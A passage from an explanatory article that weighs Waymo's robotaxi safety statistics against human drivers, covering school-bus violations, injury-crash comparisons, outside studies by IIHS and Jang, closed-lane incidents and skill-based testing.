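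That ratio exaggerates the difference. A robotaxi drives all day, while a private car is parked for most of it, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles rarely go near the school district's buses. A fair comparison would use the share of stopped buses that each kind of driver passed, which would require knowing how many each met. If a Waymo car drove seven times as far as a private car and met three times as many stopped buses per mile, it would have met 21 times as many buses and still passed about three times as large a share of them. With other assumptions, the gap could be larger or disappear.

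Axios reported in December 2025 that Waymo said its November software update had raised its performance around school buses above the human level. The violations that followed make this claim harder to accept, but they don't disprove it without a count of how many buses its cars encountered.

School Transportation News adds that only 1% of drivers who get a ticket offend again, whereas Waymo repeated the violation 24 times. Treating the fleet as one driver is reasonable in a sense, but the fleet has many cars on the road at once and so has more chances to repeat a violation than one person does.

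Closed lanes and wrong-way driving are even harder to compare. People also drive into work zones and up one-way streets, but their mistakes tend to be recorded only if they crash or an officer sees them. Waymo's recalls include entries that ended without contact. Comparing all of these with human crashes would make the robotaxis look worse than they are, but comparing only crashes would leave out the entries that worried California.

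### Waymo's safety record

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been involved in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

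| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. Both sets include crashes regardless of who was at fault. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury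 crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

The small number of serious crashes, three, doesn't affect the conclusion much. If we take the human figure as exact, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough. More than 39,000 Americans died in vehicle crashes in one recent year, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so an average driver would be involved in about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 5% of the time by luck.

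Outside researchers broadly agree with Waymo about injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS had to judge from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

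*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This might make driverless cars look safer than they are if they cause others to hit them by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

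Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had nobody inside to hurt. Among crashes above his severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down 82%. So empty cars may make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't explain most of the reduction.

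A more basic objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Waymo can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does cite an insurance study that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles from 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those vehicles.

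### What a crash rate leaves out

These statistics don't include Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026, which happened after the June cutoff. They would have been left out anyway, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus or through a group of road workers without hitting anyone, the trip adds miles to its record but no crashes.

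Eleven incidents without an injury are also poor evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had an independent 10% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the eleven did. To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, Waymo's cars would have had to enter closed lanes about 29 times without hurting anyone, and collecting that evidence would have put people at risk. California therefore had good reason to call the freeway driving an imminent hazard before anyone was hurt.

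The overall rate also combines every version of the software that Waymo has used. The August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses changed the total very little, even though it affected the whole fleet. An average can also improve while the danger shifts towards particular people. For example, crashes at intersections could fall while road workers face more danger because the cars ignore their cones.

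Another reason for concern about rare foolish mistakes, according to Brachman, is that we can't predict when a learned system will do something shocking. People make errors too, he told TechTarget, but we know roughly what to expect from someone if we have a reasonable idea of their competence. Road workers lay out cones and warning signs based on the mistakes human drivers tend to make, which may protect the workers less well from a machine that makes different ones.

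The public health argument, by contrast, favours deployment. Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. If regulators had applied Brachman and Levesque's rule against deployment to Waymo, people would have driven those 271 million miles instead, and by the company's estimate there would have been 841 more crashes with injuries. Brachman and Levesque need a stronger defence of a rule that forbids safer cars because they sometimes behave foolishly.

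Regulators can limit where a fleet drives. California barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, where the evidence of fewer injuries comes from. This restriction fits both the crash statistics and the closed-lane incidents better than a general ban or approval would.

Separate tests of each driving skill could help regulators draw such lines before an incident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. That crash rate alone would have been enough warning. Skill tests would be more useful for a fleet like Waymo's,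 whose crash rate can stay low even if its cars handle one situation badly. An outside tester who included stopped school buses could fail the car on that skill before it hit a child.
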